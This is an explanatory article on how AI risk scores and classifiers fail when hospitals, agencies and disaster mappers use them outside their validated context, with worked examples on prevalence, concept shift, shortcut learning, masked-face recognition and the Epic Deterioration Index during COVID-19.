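# Using AI systems outside their validated context in emergencies: how they fail and what guards against it

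## What is an AI system's validated context, and what counts as repurposing?

Hospitals, public agencies and armed forces use AI systems to score, sort and flag cases, for example to identify patients who may soon need intensive care, benefit claims that look fraudulent, or brain scans that a radiologist should read first. Developers normally test such a system on specific people, data and tasks. The system's validated context is the set of circumstances those tests covered. In an emergency such as an epidemic, flood or war, institutions seldom have a tool tested for that event, and staff may use the one they have anyway. Repurposing means deliberately applying a system to a population, outcome, decision or setting outside its validated context.

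Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine, where statisticians study clinical prediction models, which are formulas that estimate a patient's risk from facts about them. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that such a model can be called valid only for the populations and settings in which someone has assessed it. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates the chance of a heart attack in patients who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built and checked it in Manchester hospitals, so the evidence is relevant to a hospital there. A London hospital needs a new test of the same formula, and a further study from Australia and New Zealand is of little help to it.

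People can mistake "validated" for a mark of approval, but many models that went through some form of validation still perform poorly, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that a single study is only a snapshot, because patients differ between places, staff measure them differently, and both change over time. Sperrin and colleagues, however, accept a careful test on the development dataset itself if it is large and already represents the intended patients. On either view, validation supports a claim about a particular use, and that claim weakens as a new use departs from the original.

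This reasoning also holds outside hospitals, but the evidence there is often harder to get. A hospital soon learns whether a patient got worse. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that an employer mostly sees the performance of the people it hired. A test on past employees is therefore weak evidence about the kind of applicants the employer used to reject.

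### The parts of a validated context

A hypothetical alert system at a city hospital computes a score for each patient on the wards every hour and messages a nurse when a score is high.

The population is every adult on the general medical and surgical wards, from the first hour after admission. It excludes children, maternity patients and people already in intensive care. The time at which patients enter the population matters as well as who they are. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data*, a study that applied published models to new patient records, lists the date of entry and the period the prediction covers among the details a model's report must state before anyone can test the model elsewhere.

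The inputs are age, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and three blood tests. The recorded values depend partly on the habits of the person taking the measurements. Van Calster and colleagues describe an analysis of 40 clinicians in 19 hospitals in which the recorded share of patients on hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20%. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

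The model predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. That outcome records a staff action, which requires a free bed as well as a sick patient. When no beds are free, the outcome no longer tracks illness, but the displayed score doesn't show this.

The decision is which patient a rapid-response nurse examines next. A false alarm takes up ten minutes of the nurse's time, and a miss leaves the patient with ordinary ward care. The users are those nurses, whom the hospital trained on the alert and who can overrule it. In their workflow, doctors still see every patient on their rounds, flagged or not. Test results from such a ward apply to the model, nurses and workflow together. Mukundan and colleagues argue the same for AI-assisted diagnosis, where a successful trial supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow but does not show that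 the model would do well alone.

The last part of the validated context is the operating conditions. The hospital ran its test in an ordinary winter, with vital signs taken every four hours, a working network and the usual number of nurses.

### The basic measures of accuracy

Suppose the hospital tested the alert on 1,000 patients, and 100 of them went to intensive care. The prevalence, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, is then 10%.

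| | Went to intensive care | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the alert flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A ward nurse cares more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true cases, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

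All three figures depend on the threshold, the score at which the alert goes off. If the hospital lowers it, the alert might catch 90 of the 100 true cases but also raise 200 false alarms. Sensitivity would then rise to 90%, specificity would fall to 78%, and the positive predictive value would drop to 31%.

The AUC measures how well the scores rank true cases above non-cases across all thresholds. Pairing each of the 100 true cases with each of the 900 non-cases gives 90,000 pairs, and the AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the true case has the higher score. If there are 81,000 such pairs, the AUC is 0.9. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Medical papers often call the same quantity the c-statistic or c-index. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the actual frequency of the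 outcome. If the alert is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk will go to intensive care. Halving every score would make the predicted risks too low without changing the AUC.

### Five kinds of change

The best-measured kind of repurposing is use on a new population. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies, some with overlapping patients, in which researchers ran imaging software for adults on children without adapting it. All but two reported worse performance. One commercial tool for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 26 to 39% in adolescents, against an expected 68 to 100% in adults. Performance can also fall on one measure but not another. A model that sorts thyroid nodules kept its sensitivity in young patients (87.5%, against 87% in adults), but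 its specificity fell from 52 to 36%, which a check for missed cancers alone would not have shown.

When the outcome is new, the people being scored may be the same, but the institution treats the score as a measure of something other than what the model predicts. The invented hospital might read a patient's risk of being moved to intensive care as their risk of death. Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer whose model predicts how long people stay in a job and whose managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Such a reading can be baseless even when the forecast is accurate. This gap between what a model predicts and what people take its score to mean is called target mismatch.

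Using the same prediction for a new decision can make its errors more harmful. Evidence for this comes from stroke care. Several companies sell software that flags scans with a suspected large vessel occlusion, a blockage of one of the brain's large arteries, so that a specialist reads them sooner. In its letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, reminded hospitals that this software is meant for prioritising scans, not for diagnosis. An unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and some products were not designed or tested to detect blockages in every artery in the brain. A missed blockage is tolerable when the software only reorders the queue, because a physician still reads every scan, but it may go uncorrected if the software is used for diagnosis.

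In the same letter, the FDA insisted that the software must never replace a physician's reading. If a hospital stopped reading unflagged scans, or read them less carefully, more patients would go untreated even though the software's code and sensitivity had not changed.

New operating conditions are harder to notice, since the people, question and decision may all stay the same. In a crowded ward, for example, nurses take vital signs every twelve hours, so the alert uses outdated readings. Van Calster and colleagues note that even a stricter measurement protocol than the one used for the development data may lower a model's performance.

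Emergencies tend to bring several of these changes at once. If the invented hospital opens a field ward for a new infection and sends home anyone with a low score without a doctor's examination, it has changed the patients, the question (now whether the person is safe at home for a week), the decision, the conditions and the amount of review. Checking only the change in patients would leave the other four unexamined.

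### Drift, misuse and off-label use

Sometimes the setting changes around a tool already in use, even though nobody has repurposed it. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report how its predictions compared with actual deaths over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, average predicted mortality was 5.6% and observed mortality was 4.1%. By the end, predicted mortality had risen to 7.6% while observed mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The ranking of patients by risk showed no systematic decline. A tool can also change its own setting. If staff act on a warning and prevent the event, the prediction looks wrong afterwards. Such drift needs monitoring because no one makes a decision that a committee could review.

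Repurposing differs from malicious misuse because the user's purpose is usually good and the doubt is about whether the tool works for it. A fraudster who uses a language model to write convincing lies, by contrast, has a tool that works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticize ethics guidelines for concentrating on bad actors with working products and neglecting whether the products work.

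The validated context also differs from the intended use, which is whatever purpose and conditions the developer states. Developers can state uses they haven't tested. In *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven't been tested in children*, researchers at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed the FDA's approval documents for 876 AI devices and found 149 explicitly labeled for use in children. Laborie and colleagues report that, of those 149, 28 had been validated on data that included children and 22 on adults only, while the developers of the other 99 gave no information. A radiologist who uses one of the 22 on a child follows the label but is outside the validated context. Evidence can also extend beyond the intended use. One commercial thyroid program for adults reached an AUC of around 0.92 in children, close to its adult figure, so the evidence for it now covers somewhat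 more than its intended use. Raji and colleagues add that fitness for the intended use is an incomplete standard, because some intended uses, such as reading criminality from a face, are impossible.

In American medicine, off-label use means using a drug or device in a way that the FDA has not approved. This is lawful, and clinicians are "still at liberty" to depart from the label, according to BioWorld's *FDA advises on intended use of software*. However, *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* notes that providers can be legally responsible if they harm a patient by doing so.

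Radiologists disagree about how far that freedom should extend to AI. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls it unacceptable to use AI for off-label tasks or to use a tool meant as a second reader as the first reader. The American College of Radiology, in *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources*, wants AI for children to be designed for them and shown to work in them. Whitney et al. accept that off-label use of imaging AI can be medically and ethically problematic but argue that a total ban would sacrifice real benefits. They propose that developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients share responsibility and agree on safeguards in advance.

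The permissive side's best argument is that few devices are labelled for children. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* (2026) gives a strict count of 42 devices with a specific paediatric age label, or 4.4% of those the FDA had authorised by June 2024. Following the label does not fully protect children either. The American College of Radiology's memo *Triage algorithms for medical imaging pose a safety risk to children* (2022) warns that in hospitals treating both adults and children, software that moves urgent adult scans up a shared queue can leave a child's urgent scan waiting.

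The evidence supports restricting repurposed use rather than banning it or leaving it unrestricted. Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran chest X-ray software on 2,273 images of children and found a sensitivity of 67.2% and a positive predictive value of 57.7%. When they excluded children aged two or younger and the finding of an enlarged heart, those figures rose to 86.4% and 79.7%. They chose these exclusions and measured their effect on the same images, so the improvement may be overstated. Still, finding these limits required testing the software in children, since neither the label nor a clinician's general sense of the software would have revealed them.

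### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a "validity case" that would make such boundaries explicit. It is a reasoned account of the evidence for one claim on which an institution means to act. The institution states what it infers from the output, about whom, in what setting and over what period, and for which decision. It explains why the data measure what it says they measure, what could undermine the inference, and why evidence gathered elsewhere applies to its own setting. It also specifies who responds to challenges, which changes require a fresh assessment, and who can suspend use. The developer supplies evidence of capabilities and known limits, the institution justifies the local use, and a designated assessor examines whether the evidence supports that use.

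In the field ward, the claim is that a low score means an infected adult can safely spend a week at home. The evidence concerns whether ordinary ward patients, still watched by a nurse and a doctor, were moved to intensive care within 24 hours. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish four findings: the claim has no defensible meaning, the evidence is insufficient, the evidence supports a bounded use, or the evidence contradicts the claim. This claim is clear but has insufficient evidence, and in such cases they prescribe more evidence, a narrower use or no reliance at all. The hospital might let a low score prompt a doctor to consider discharge, and name the medical director as the person who can switch the system off if readmissions climb.

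Nobody has yet tested whether validity cases improve decisions, and according to the proposal, a completed template gives no assurance. The proposal was developed from Indian constitutional law on privacy, uses hiring, health care and legal advice as examples, and includes no timetable for a crisis. A short validity case would probably still be feasible in a crisis, since a committee can spend an afternoon writing down the claim, the patients, the evidence and who can stop the tool.

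### What an emergency adds

Most obviously, there may be too little time for validation in an emergency. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. If 10% of patients have the outcome, as in the invented alert example, the study needs 1,000 to 2,000 patients, and the hospital must then wait to see what happens to them.

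Staff are also short, and the people who could check a tool are busy treating patients. Pressure also changes how they use it. Commenting on the stroke letter, one physician quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* speculated that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do their best for a patient with little time. The FDA itself said providers might not know the intended use, in which case some of them left the validated context unintentionally.

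A new disease has no past records on which to test an AI system, and other issues can draw attention away from testing. Raji and colleagues write that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people raised concerns about the privacy and security of new AI tools, while the tools' usefulness went untested for some time.

Finally, delay is more harmful in an emergency than in an ordinary year. If a hospital postpones a new alert in a quiet winter, its existing care still works tolerably well. But a hospital with forty critically ill patients and ten free beds has to choose among them tonight by some method, and the alternatives to the score may be just as untested.

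## Why does accuracy measured in one setting fail to carry over to another?

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it processes in use. It can change the system's accuracy even if the software stays the same. There are several distinct kinds of shift, and an institution can easily mistake one for another. Simple arithmetic can correct for one kind, but others require data from the new setting.

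The hypothetical ward alert warns a nurse that a patient may soon need intensive care. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 90%, and in an ordinary month 7% of patients go to intensive care. Out of 1,000 patients, the alert flags 56 of the 70 who go to intensive care and 93 of the 930 who do not. Its positive predictive value is therefore 56 out of 149 flagged patients, or about 38%.

To keep the changes apart, let x be a patient's readings and y the outcome, which is 1 if the patient goes to intensive care and 0 otherwise. P(x) describes the mix of patients who arrive. A risk model estimates P(y | x), the probability of outcome y for a patient with readings x. The same data can also be described by the prevalence, π, which is the proportion of patients who go to intensive care, and P(x | y), which is how the readings are distributed among those patients and among everyone else.

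### Changed inputs

In the mildest shift, the mix of patients, P(x), changes, but the risk for a patient with given readings, P(y | x), does not. A model that estimated this risk correctly for every kind of patient would still estimate it correctly after the shift.

An alert's measured accuracy can change even when no individual's risk does. Suppose an alert predicts which patients will go to intensive care. At every age, 7% of patients go, and the alert catches 80% of them. Among patients who don't go, it raises false alarms for 5% of those under 70 and 20% of those who are older. With two younger patients for each older one, the alert's specificity is 90% and its positive predictive value is 38%. If a flood then forces local care homes to send their residents to the hospital and the ratio reverses, specificity falls to 85% and positive predictive value to 29%.

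Few models estimate risk accurately for every kind of patient, however. Developers fit models to the cases they have, so a prediction for a case unlike any of those is an extrapolation. The COVID-19 pandemic produced a carefully measured example when people began wearing masks. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 face recognition algorithms submitted before the pandemic. Each algorithm had to decide whether a photograph taken at a US border crossing showed the same person as an earlier photograph from an immigration application. The team used software to draw masks on the border photographs and left the application photographs unchanged. The full set held 6.2 million images of a million people. The team also had the border photographs without masks, so it could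 isolate the effect of the mask.

When set to admit no more than 1 in 100,000 impostors, the most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 0.3% of bare-faced travellers and about 5% of those wearing the mask that covered the most. Some algorithms that had wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of bare faces failed on 20 to 50% of masked images, so accuracy on bare faces was a poor predictor of accuracy on masked ones. For the median algorithm, wrongful rejections rose about tenfold when the mask left the nose uncovered, 25-fold when it sat in the typical position and 36-fold when it reached nearly to the eyes. Wrongful acceptances mostly fell a little, so the additional errors mainly affected genuine travellers. Ngan and colleagues point out that a second attempt, which normally helps someone who posed badly, may not help when the algorithm fails on masks systematically.

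Error rates at an actual checkpoint could differ, because drawn masks fit every face, come in one flat colour, and don't affect a camera's exposure as a real black mask might. The figures are also out of date. Four months later, the same team's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020) covered algorithms submitted after the pandemic began and found evidence that a number of developers had adapted theirs to masks.

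### Changed prevalence

The correctable shift is one in which only the prevalence, π, changes. True cases and non-cases each look the same as before, so P(x | y) does not change.

Suppose a severe wave of a familiar infection raises the share of ward patients who need intensive care from 7% to 26%. Of 1,000 patients, 260 now need it, and the alert flags 208 of them, along with 74 of the other 740. The positive predictive value rises to 74%. But the alert also misses 52 patients instead of 14, and the share of patients without an alert who will need intensive care rises from 1.6% to 7.2%. A nurse who responds to alerts would think the tool had improved, while a doctor who sends a patient home because there was no alert would be taking more than four times the previous risk.

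The predicted risks need correcting as well. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with readings x is a true case are

odds = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common these readings are among true cases than among other patients. If it stays fixed while the prevalence moves from π to π′, only the second bracket changes, and so

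new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)].

A predicted risk of 20% is odds of 0.25. The prevalence odds are 0.075 at 7% and 0.351 at 26%, which is about 4.7 times as high. Multiplying 0.25 by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.17, or a risk of 54%. An uncorrected model would still display 20% for these patients, even though more than half of them will need intensive care.

Prevalence also distorts the simplest measure of accuracy, the share of cases a tool classifies correctly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, trained a model on satellite images from past disasters and applied it, without adapting it, to two of the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. It classified 86% of buildings correctly in the area of the Eaton Fire and 35% in that of the Palisades Fire, but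 it was almost useless for finding damaged buildings in either area. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is zero for a tool that finds no true cases, was below 1% for both fires. The share of correct classifications differed because the Eaton Fire had damaged about 14% of the buildings in the study area and the Palisades Fire about 65%. A program that labelled every building undamaged would also have scored about 86% and 35%.

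### A changed relation between inputs and outcome

A new disease may cause the same fast breathing and low oxygen as the old one, but with most patients recovering on the ward. The same readings then no longer carry the same risk. Statisticians call this change in P(y | x) concept shift. If the prevalence is still 7% and the alert still catches 80% of true cases, but its specificity falls from 90% to 70%, it raises 279 false alarms per 1,000 patients instead of 93. Its positive predictive value drops from 38% to about 17%, so a nurse makes about six visits for each true case instead of fewer than three. Hospitals faced a version of this problem with their sepsis alerts in 2020.

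*Quantum-Grassmann-Plucker Token Mixing for Deep Learning-Based Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) compared several designs for a model that grades building damage. One design recognised 84.5% of undamaged buildings in disasters it had trained on, but only 56.7% after a tornado in Tuscaloosa that was not in its training data. It labelled about a third of the undamaged buildings there as slightly damaged. The design that did best on undamaged buildings in Tuscaloosa recognised 68.3% of them.

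The prevalence correction fails in such a case because it assumes that the likelihood ratio is unchanged. At 7% prevalence, a predicted risk of 20% means the patient's readings are about 3.3 times as common among true cases as among patients who will recover. If the new disease makes those readings three times as common among patients who will recover, the ratio falls to 1.1. If prevalence also rises to 26%, the true risk is 28%, but the correction gives 54%.

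Correcting for prevalence can even move risk estimates in the wrong direction. In the new-disease example, prevalence stays at 7%, but alerts rise from 149 to 335 per 1,000 patients. Hospital staff might conclude that more patients are deteriorating. If only prevalence had changed, 335 alerts would imply a prevalence of 34%, and the correction would raise a patient's estimated risk from 20% to 63%. But that patient's true risk has fallen to about 8%, because the same readings are now three times as common among patients who recover.

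Wang and colleagues set out the same ambiguity for damaged buildings. They write the images from a disaster as a mixture,

P(x) = π P(x | damaged) + (1 − π) P(x | undamaged),

and an agency with fresh satellite images but no ground reports observes only the left side. More images that resemble rubble may mean more rubble, or they may mean that undamaged roofs in this town look different. They add that a common remedy, which adjusts a model until old and new images look alike to it overall, need not line up damaged with damaged and undamaged with undamaged. To separate the two explanations, an institution needs at least some cases from the new setting whose outcome it knows.

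### Shortcuts

The relation a model learned between inputs and outcome can also fail to hold in a new setting because the model relied on a cue that was linked to the outcome only in the development data. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the best-known demonstration concerns COVID-19.

In 2020, many teams reported AI systems that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained a neural network on the kind of data those teams had used (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020 preprint, journal version 2021). The 408 positive X-rays came from websites and figures in scientific papers, while the roughly 112,000 negative ones came from a single American hospital. The network could therefore use any systematic difference between the two collections, medical or not, to distinguish infected from uninfected patients.

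DeGrave and colleagues report that the network had an AUC of 0.992 on unused images from the same collections and 0.76 on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. They had expected a model trained on the Spanish images to do better, because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. But it scored 0.995 on unused Spanish images and 0.70 on images from the original collections.

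To find out what the networks were using, the team mapped which parts of an image most affected the output. These sometimes included the lungs, but also the edges of the picture and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the collections. When the team swapped the letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the uninfected patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size, repeated a thousand times, seldom had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders higher in another image, to where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds.

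This is good evidence of a shortcut because the team altered the suspected cue, measured the effect, and tested rival explanations. Simpler models had the same gap between old and new hospitals, which suggests that model complexity wasn't the cause. The gap also remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because different standards for calling someone infected might have caused the gap. Images chosen for publication probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a person can test positive with clear lungs.

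DeGrave and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about test results from a second hospital. Networks could infer a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at both the original hospital and a new one. If the disease is more common among men at both hospitals, a model could pass the second test partly by detecting men.

How common such shortcuts are depends on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later study, tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with classifiers that each detect a single irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness. Sharpness and contrast both predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals, though those three could still contain other shortcuts.

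The problem also occurs outside medicine. *xFBD* (2022) examined the five best entries in xView2, a contest to grade building damage from satellite images. In the contest's data, the labels of neighbouring buildings are highly correlated, so a model can score well by grading the neighbourhood as a whole. When the researchers spliced a single damaged building into an intact scene, all five entries were "surprisingly blind" to it. Such a model might map a burnt-out district well but miss one collapsed house on an intact street.

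### Target mismatch

In all the cases so far, the tool was predicting the right outcome. In a target mismatch, the model estimates P(y | x), but the new decision depends on a different outcome, z. This can happen even when the data stay the same.

If the hospital uses the ward alert to decide who can go home, y is still a move to intensive care within a day, but z is deterioration within a week. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 patients will deteriorate within a week, including 70 who go to intensive care on the first day and 80 who worsen later. Those 80 look no different today from patients who recover, so the alert flags 10% of them, or 8. It also flags 56 of the 70, so its sensitivity for deterioration within a week is 64 out of 150, or 43%. Among the 851 patients without an alert, 1.6% will go to intensive care within a day, as in the original test, but 10% will deteriorate within a week.

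The tool would pass if the hospital repeated the original test, so the test wouldn't reveal this. The hospital also can't correct the scores without following some patients for a week, because its records contain y but not z. The choice of target also matters when developers first build a tool. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that X-ray models should predict a graded measure of how much COVID-19 is visible in the lungs, rather than whether the patient is infected, because an X-ray may not show the infection.

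### Changed recording and testing practice

Sometimes patients and their risks stay the same, but the data recorded about them changes. For example, a new oxygen sensor that reads two points low changes the model's input for every patient. More often in an emergency, staff start to record the outcome differently, which makes the model's predictions less accurate and any check of them less reliable.

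In the severe wave, 26% of patients, or 260 per 1,000, need intensive care. If there are beds for only 70 of those 260, the records will show 70 moves to intensive care per 1,000 patients, the same as in an ordinary month. An analyst who uses those records to correct for prevalence would apply a ratio of one and leave a predicted risk of 20% unchanged, although the patient's chance of needing intensive care is 54%.

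The same records understate how often the alert is right. It flags 282 patients, of whom 208 need intensive care, so its positive predictive value is 74%. If all 70 beds go to flagged patients, only 70 alerts are recorded as correct and the other 212 are recorded as false alarms, which lowers the measured value to 25%. Recorded sensitivity is 100%, because everyone who got a bed had an alert.

Testing practice also affects measured accuracy. When swabs are scarce, clinicians tend to test people who are plainly ill, so the recorded cases are mostly severe ones, which are the easiest to detect. Suppose a tool catches 90% of severe infections and 40% of mild ones. If four in five recorded cases are severe, its measured sensitivity is 80%. If the hospital then tests everyone at the door and half the recorded cases are mild, that figure falls to 65%, even though the tool detects each kind of infection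 as well as before.

This problem can be worse outside medicine. An agency that investigates only the benefit claims its software flags never learns how many false claims the software missed. It therefore doesn't know the software's sensitivity or the prevalence of false claims, and it would need both to correct the accuracy figure.

### Several shifts at once

A new disaster differs from earlier ones in location, type of damage, share of buildings affected and often the satellite that takes the pictures. Research on building damage therefore measures the combined effect of several shifts on accuracy, and is some of the best evidence from outside medicine.

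Contests such as xView2 had tested models on new images of the same disasters that appeared in training. In *Assessing out-of-domain generalization for robust building damage detection*, Benson and Ecker (2020) held out whole disasters. They trained two models on 11 of the 19 disasters in the contest data and tested them on the other 8. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines finding buildings with grading their damage, the models scored 0.74 and 0.75 on familiar disasters but 0.44 and 0.61 on new ones. Some of this drop came from a shortage of training data, because the scores on new disasters rose to 0.60 and 0.67 when they held out only two or three at a time. In those trials, the model that did slightly better on familiar disasters did worse on new ones.

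Six years later, the problem persisted in a 2026 contest described by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*. The 46 teams in the final phase had to outline each building and grade its damage, using an optical image taken before the disaster and a radar image taken after it. The final test covered two 2025 disasters that were absent from the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The team that led on familiar disasters, with a score of 0.513 out of 1, scored 0.069 on these two, and the winner scored 0.182. The first ranking only weakly predicted the second, with a correlation of 0.35 across the teams ranked in both phases.

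Chen and colleagues caution that two disasters is a small sample, and that these two differed from the training data in sensor and season as well as in damage. They add that teams could submit up to 20 attempts a day against the same familiar test images, which probably inflated the earlier scores. The second-placed team's own experiment partly addresses this last concern, because the team's score fell from 0.267 to 0.148 when it held out whole disasters in internal tests that involved no leaderboard.

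The size of the loss varies considerably. In *BRIGHT* (2025), the paper that introduced the contest's dataset, models' predicted areas overlapped the true ones by 48 to 52% on the ordinary test but by less than 40% on average on unseen disasters, a moderate drop. *GeBDA* (2026) reports strong agreement between the official US government assessment of the 2023 Maui wildfires and a map from a model that had not trained on them, but this comparison was made by eye and not scored. More varied training data seem to help. In *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026), models trained on the 19 xView2 disasters generally transferred better than models trained only on floods in Pakistan.

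Adapting a model to the new event can recover much of the lost accuracy. Benson and Ecker raised the weaker model's score on the eight new disasters from 0.44 to 0.59 by averaging the model's weights over the last stretch of training and using the new images to recalculate the means and variances that scale the network's internal signals. Neither step requires labeled buildings from the new disaster. Wang and colleagues used labels for only 50 damaged buildings in each Los Angeles fire, and their method raised the F1 score from nearly zero to 93% for the Eaton Fire and 83% for the Palisades Fire.

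Adaptation without labels can also make results worse. One established method in Wang and colleagues' comparison scored 76% on a volcanic eruption but 24% on a wildfire, where the unadapted model scored 41%. An agency that checked the method only on the eruption and then used it on the wildfire would have made its map worse. Labels guard against this, and they can be available sooner in disaster mapping than in hospitals. An analyst can mark 50 burnt houses on a satellite image as soon as it arrives, while a hospital must wait a week to learn which patients deteriorate within that time.

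### Why a stable AUC can mislead

A tool's AUC reflects only the order of its scores, so an AUC in the new setting that matches the old one may falsely reassure an institution.

When only prevalence changes, the AUC stays the same, because it measures how often a true case outranks a non-case, which does not depend on how many there are of each. In the severe wave the ward alert therefore ranks patients as well as before, even though a displayed risk of 20% now means a true risk of 54%. Any rule based on the displayed risk becomes unreliable. Suppose the hospital's policy is to send a doctor to every patient whose displayed risk is at least 20%. After the shift, a patient whose true risk is 20% has a displayed risk of about 5%, so the hospital does not send a doctor.

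A threshold can also fail when every score moves together. If a new infection gives everyone on the ward a fever, and the fever adds the same amount to every patient's score, the patients' ranking and the AUC stay the same. But many patients who were below the threshold are now above it, and the nurse gets far more alerts than she can answer. If every score falls instead, the alerts stop. A fall in scores may partly explain NIST's results for masked faces, since wrongful rejections rose while wrongful acceptances mostly fell. NIST reported both error rates at a fixed threshold because most systems in use run at one, and a threshold-free summary would have hidden the errors travellers were about to face.

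The AUC can also mislead by falling when the model's estimate for each patient is as accurate as before. If a field hospital admits only people who are already short of breath, there are no longer easy comparisons between a plainly sick patient and a plainly well one, so the AUC falls.

If a model still ranks cases correctly in a new setting but its scores are too high or too low, a new threshold or recalibration may be enough. The winning team in the 2026 contest classified each scene by type of disaster and set separate thresholds for each type. It also trained its model further on the model's own most confident predictions and combined several models. Together, these changes raised its score on the two new disasters from 0.110 to 0.182. Changing the threshold cannot correct the ranking itself. The second-placed team had this problem with buildings that were damaged but still standing,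 the hardest class in its own tests. Wherever it set the threshold, it either missed most of these buildings or mislabelled many others.

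## What happened when hospitals used existing prediction tools on COVID-19 patients?

In spring 2020, hospitals filled with COVID-19 patients, whose disease was not in the data used to train the hospitals' prediction tools. Some hospitals chose to use existing risk scores on these patients, while others left old alerts running as their mix of patients changed. Hospitals record who goes to intensive care and who dies, so researchers could later compare the scores with the outcomes.

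### The Epic Deterioration Index

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals, offers them an AI tool called the Deterioration Index. Every 15 minutes it gives each ward patient a score from 0 to 100 to predict whether, within 38 hours, the patient will move to intensive care, need an emergency team or die. Its inputs include age, vital signs, heart rhythm, mental state, some blood tests and whether the patient is receiving oxygen, according to *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* (2023), by a team at the Californian health system Kaiser Permanente. Epic trained the index on more than 130,000 hospital stays of patients without COVID-19 and did not publish the details of its structure, as Cummings, Ansari and colleagues note in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021).

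Epic (2020) reported in a company post on 18 May 2020 that more than 50 health systems used the index and that organisations were finding it effective for COVID-19 patients too. Nobody outside the company had yet published a full test of that claim.

*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) tested a deterioration index at the University of Michigan. The study covered 392 hospitalisations of adults with COVID-19 who were outside intensive care between 9 March and 20 May 2020. In 103 of these (26%), the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died in hospital. The index had an AUC of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84), and its predictions did not differ by race or sex.

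The team then examined thresholds that a hospital might use. Patients who reached a score of 68.8 made up 14% of the group. The positive predictive value was 74%, and half of the warnings that came true arrived at least 24 hours ahead. But the sensitivity was only 39%. Those percentages correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Got worse | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 68.8 | 40 | 15 | 55 |
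| Never reached 68.8 | 63 | 274 | 337 |
| Total | 103 | 289 | 392 |

Most of the 55 flagged patients got worse, so an alert was a good reason to see a patient. The absence of an alert gave little reassurance, because about 19% of the other 337 patients also got worse, compared with 26% of the whole group. Singh and colleagues concluded that the index's low sensitivity limited its use as an early warning system.

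### Why a good ranking made a weak alarm

The AUC counts every pair of patients that the index ranks correctly, but many of those correct rankings don't make an alarm set at 68.8 more useful. If one patient peaks at 55 and later needs a ventilator, while another peaks at 35 and recovers, the index has ranked them correctly, but neither patient triggers an alert.

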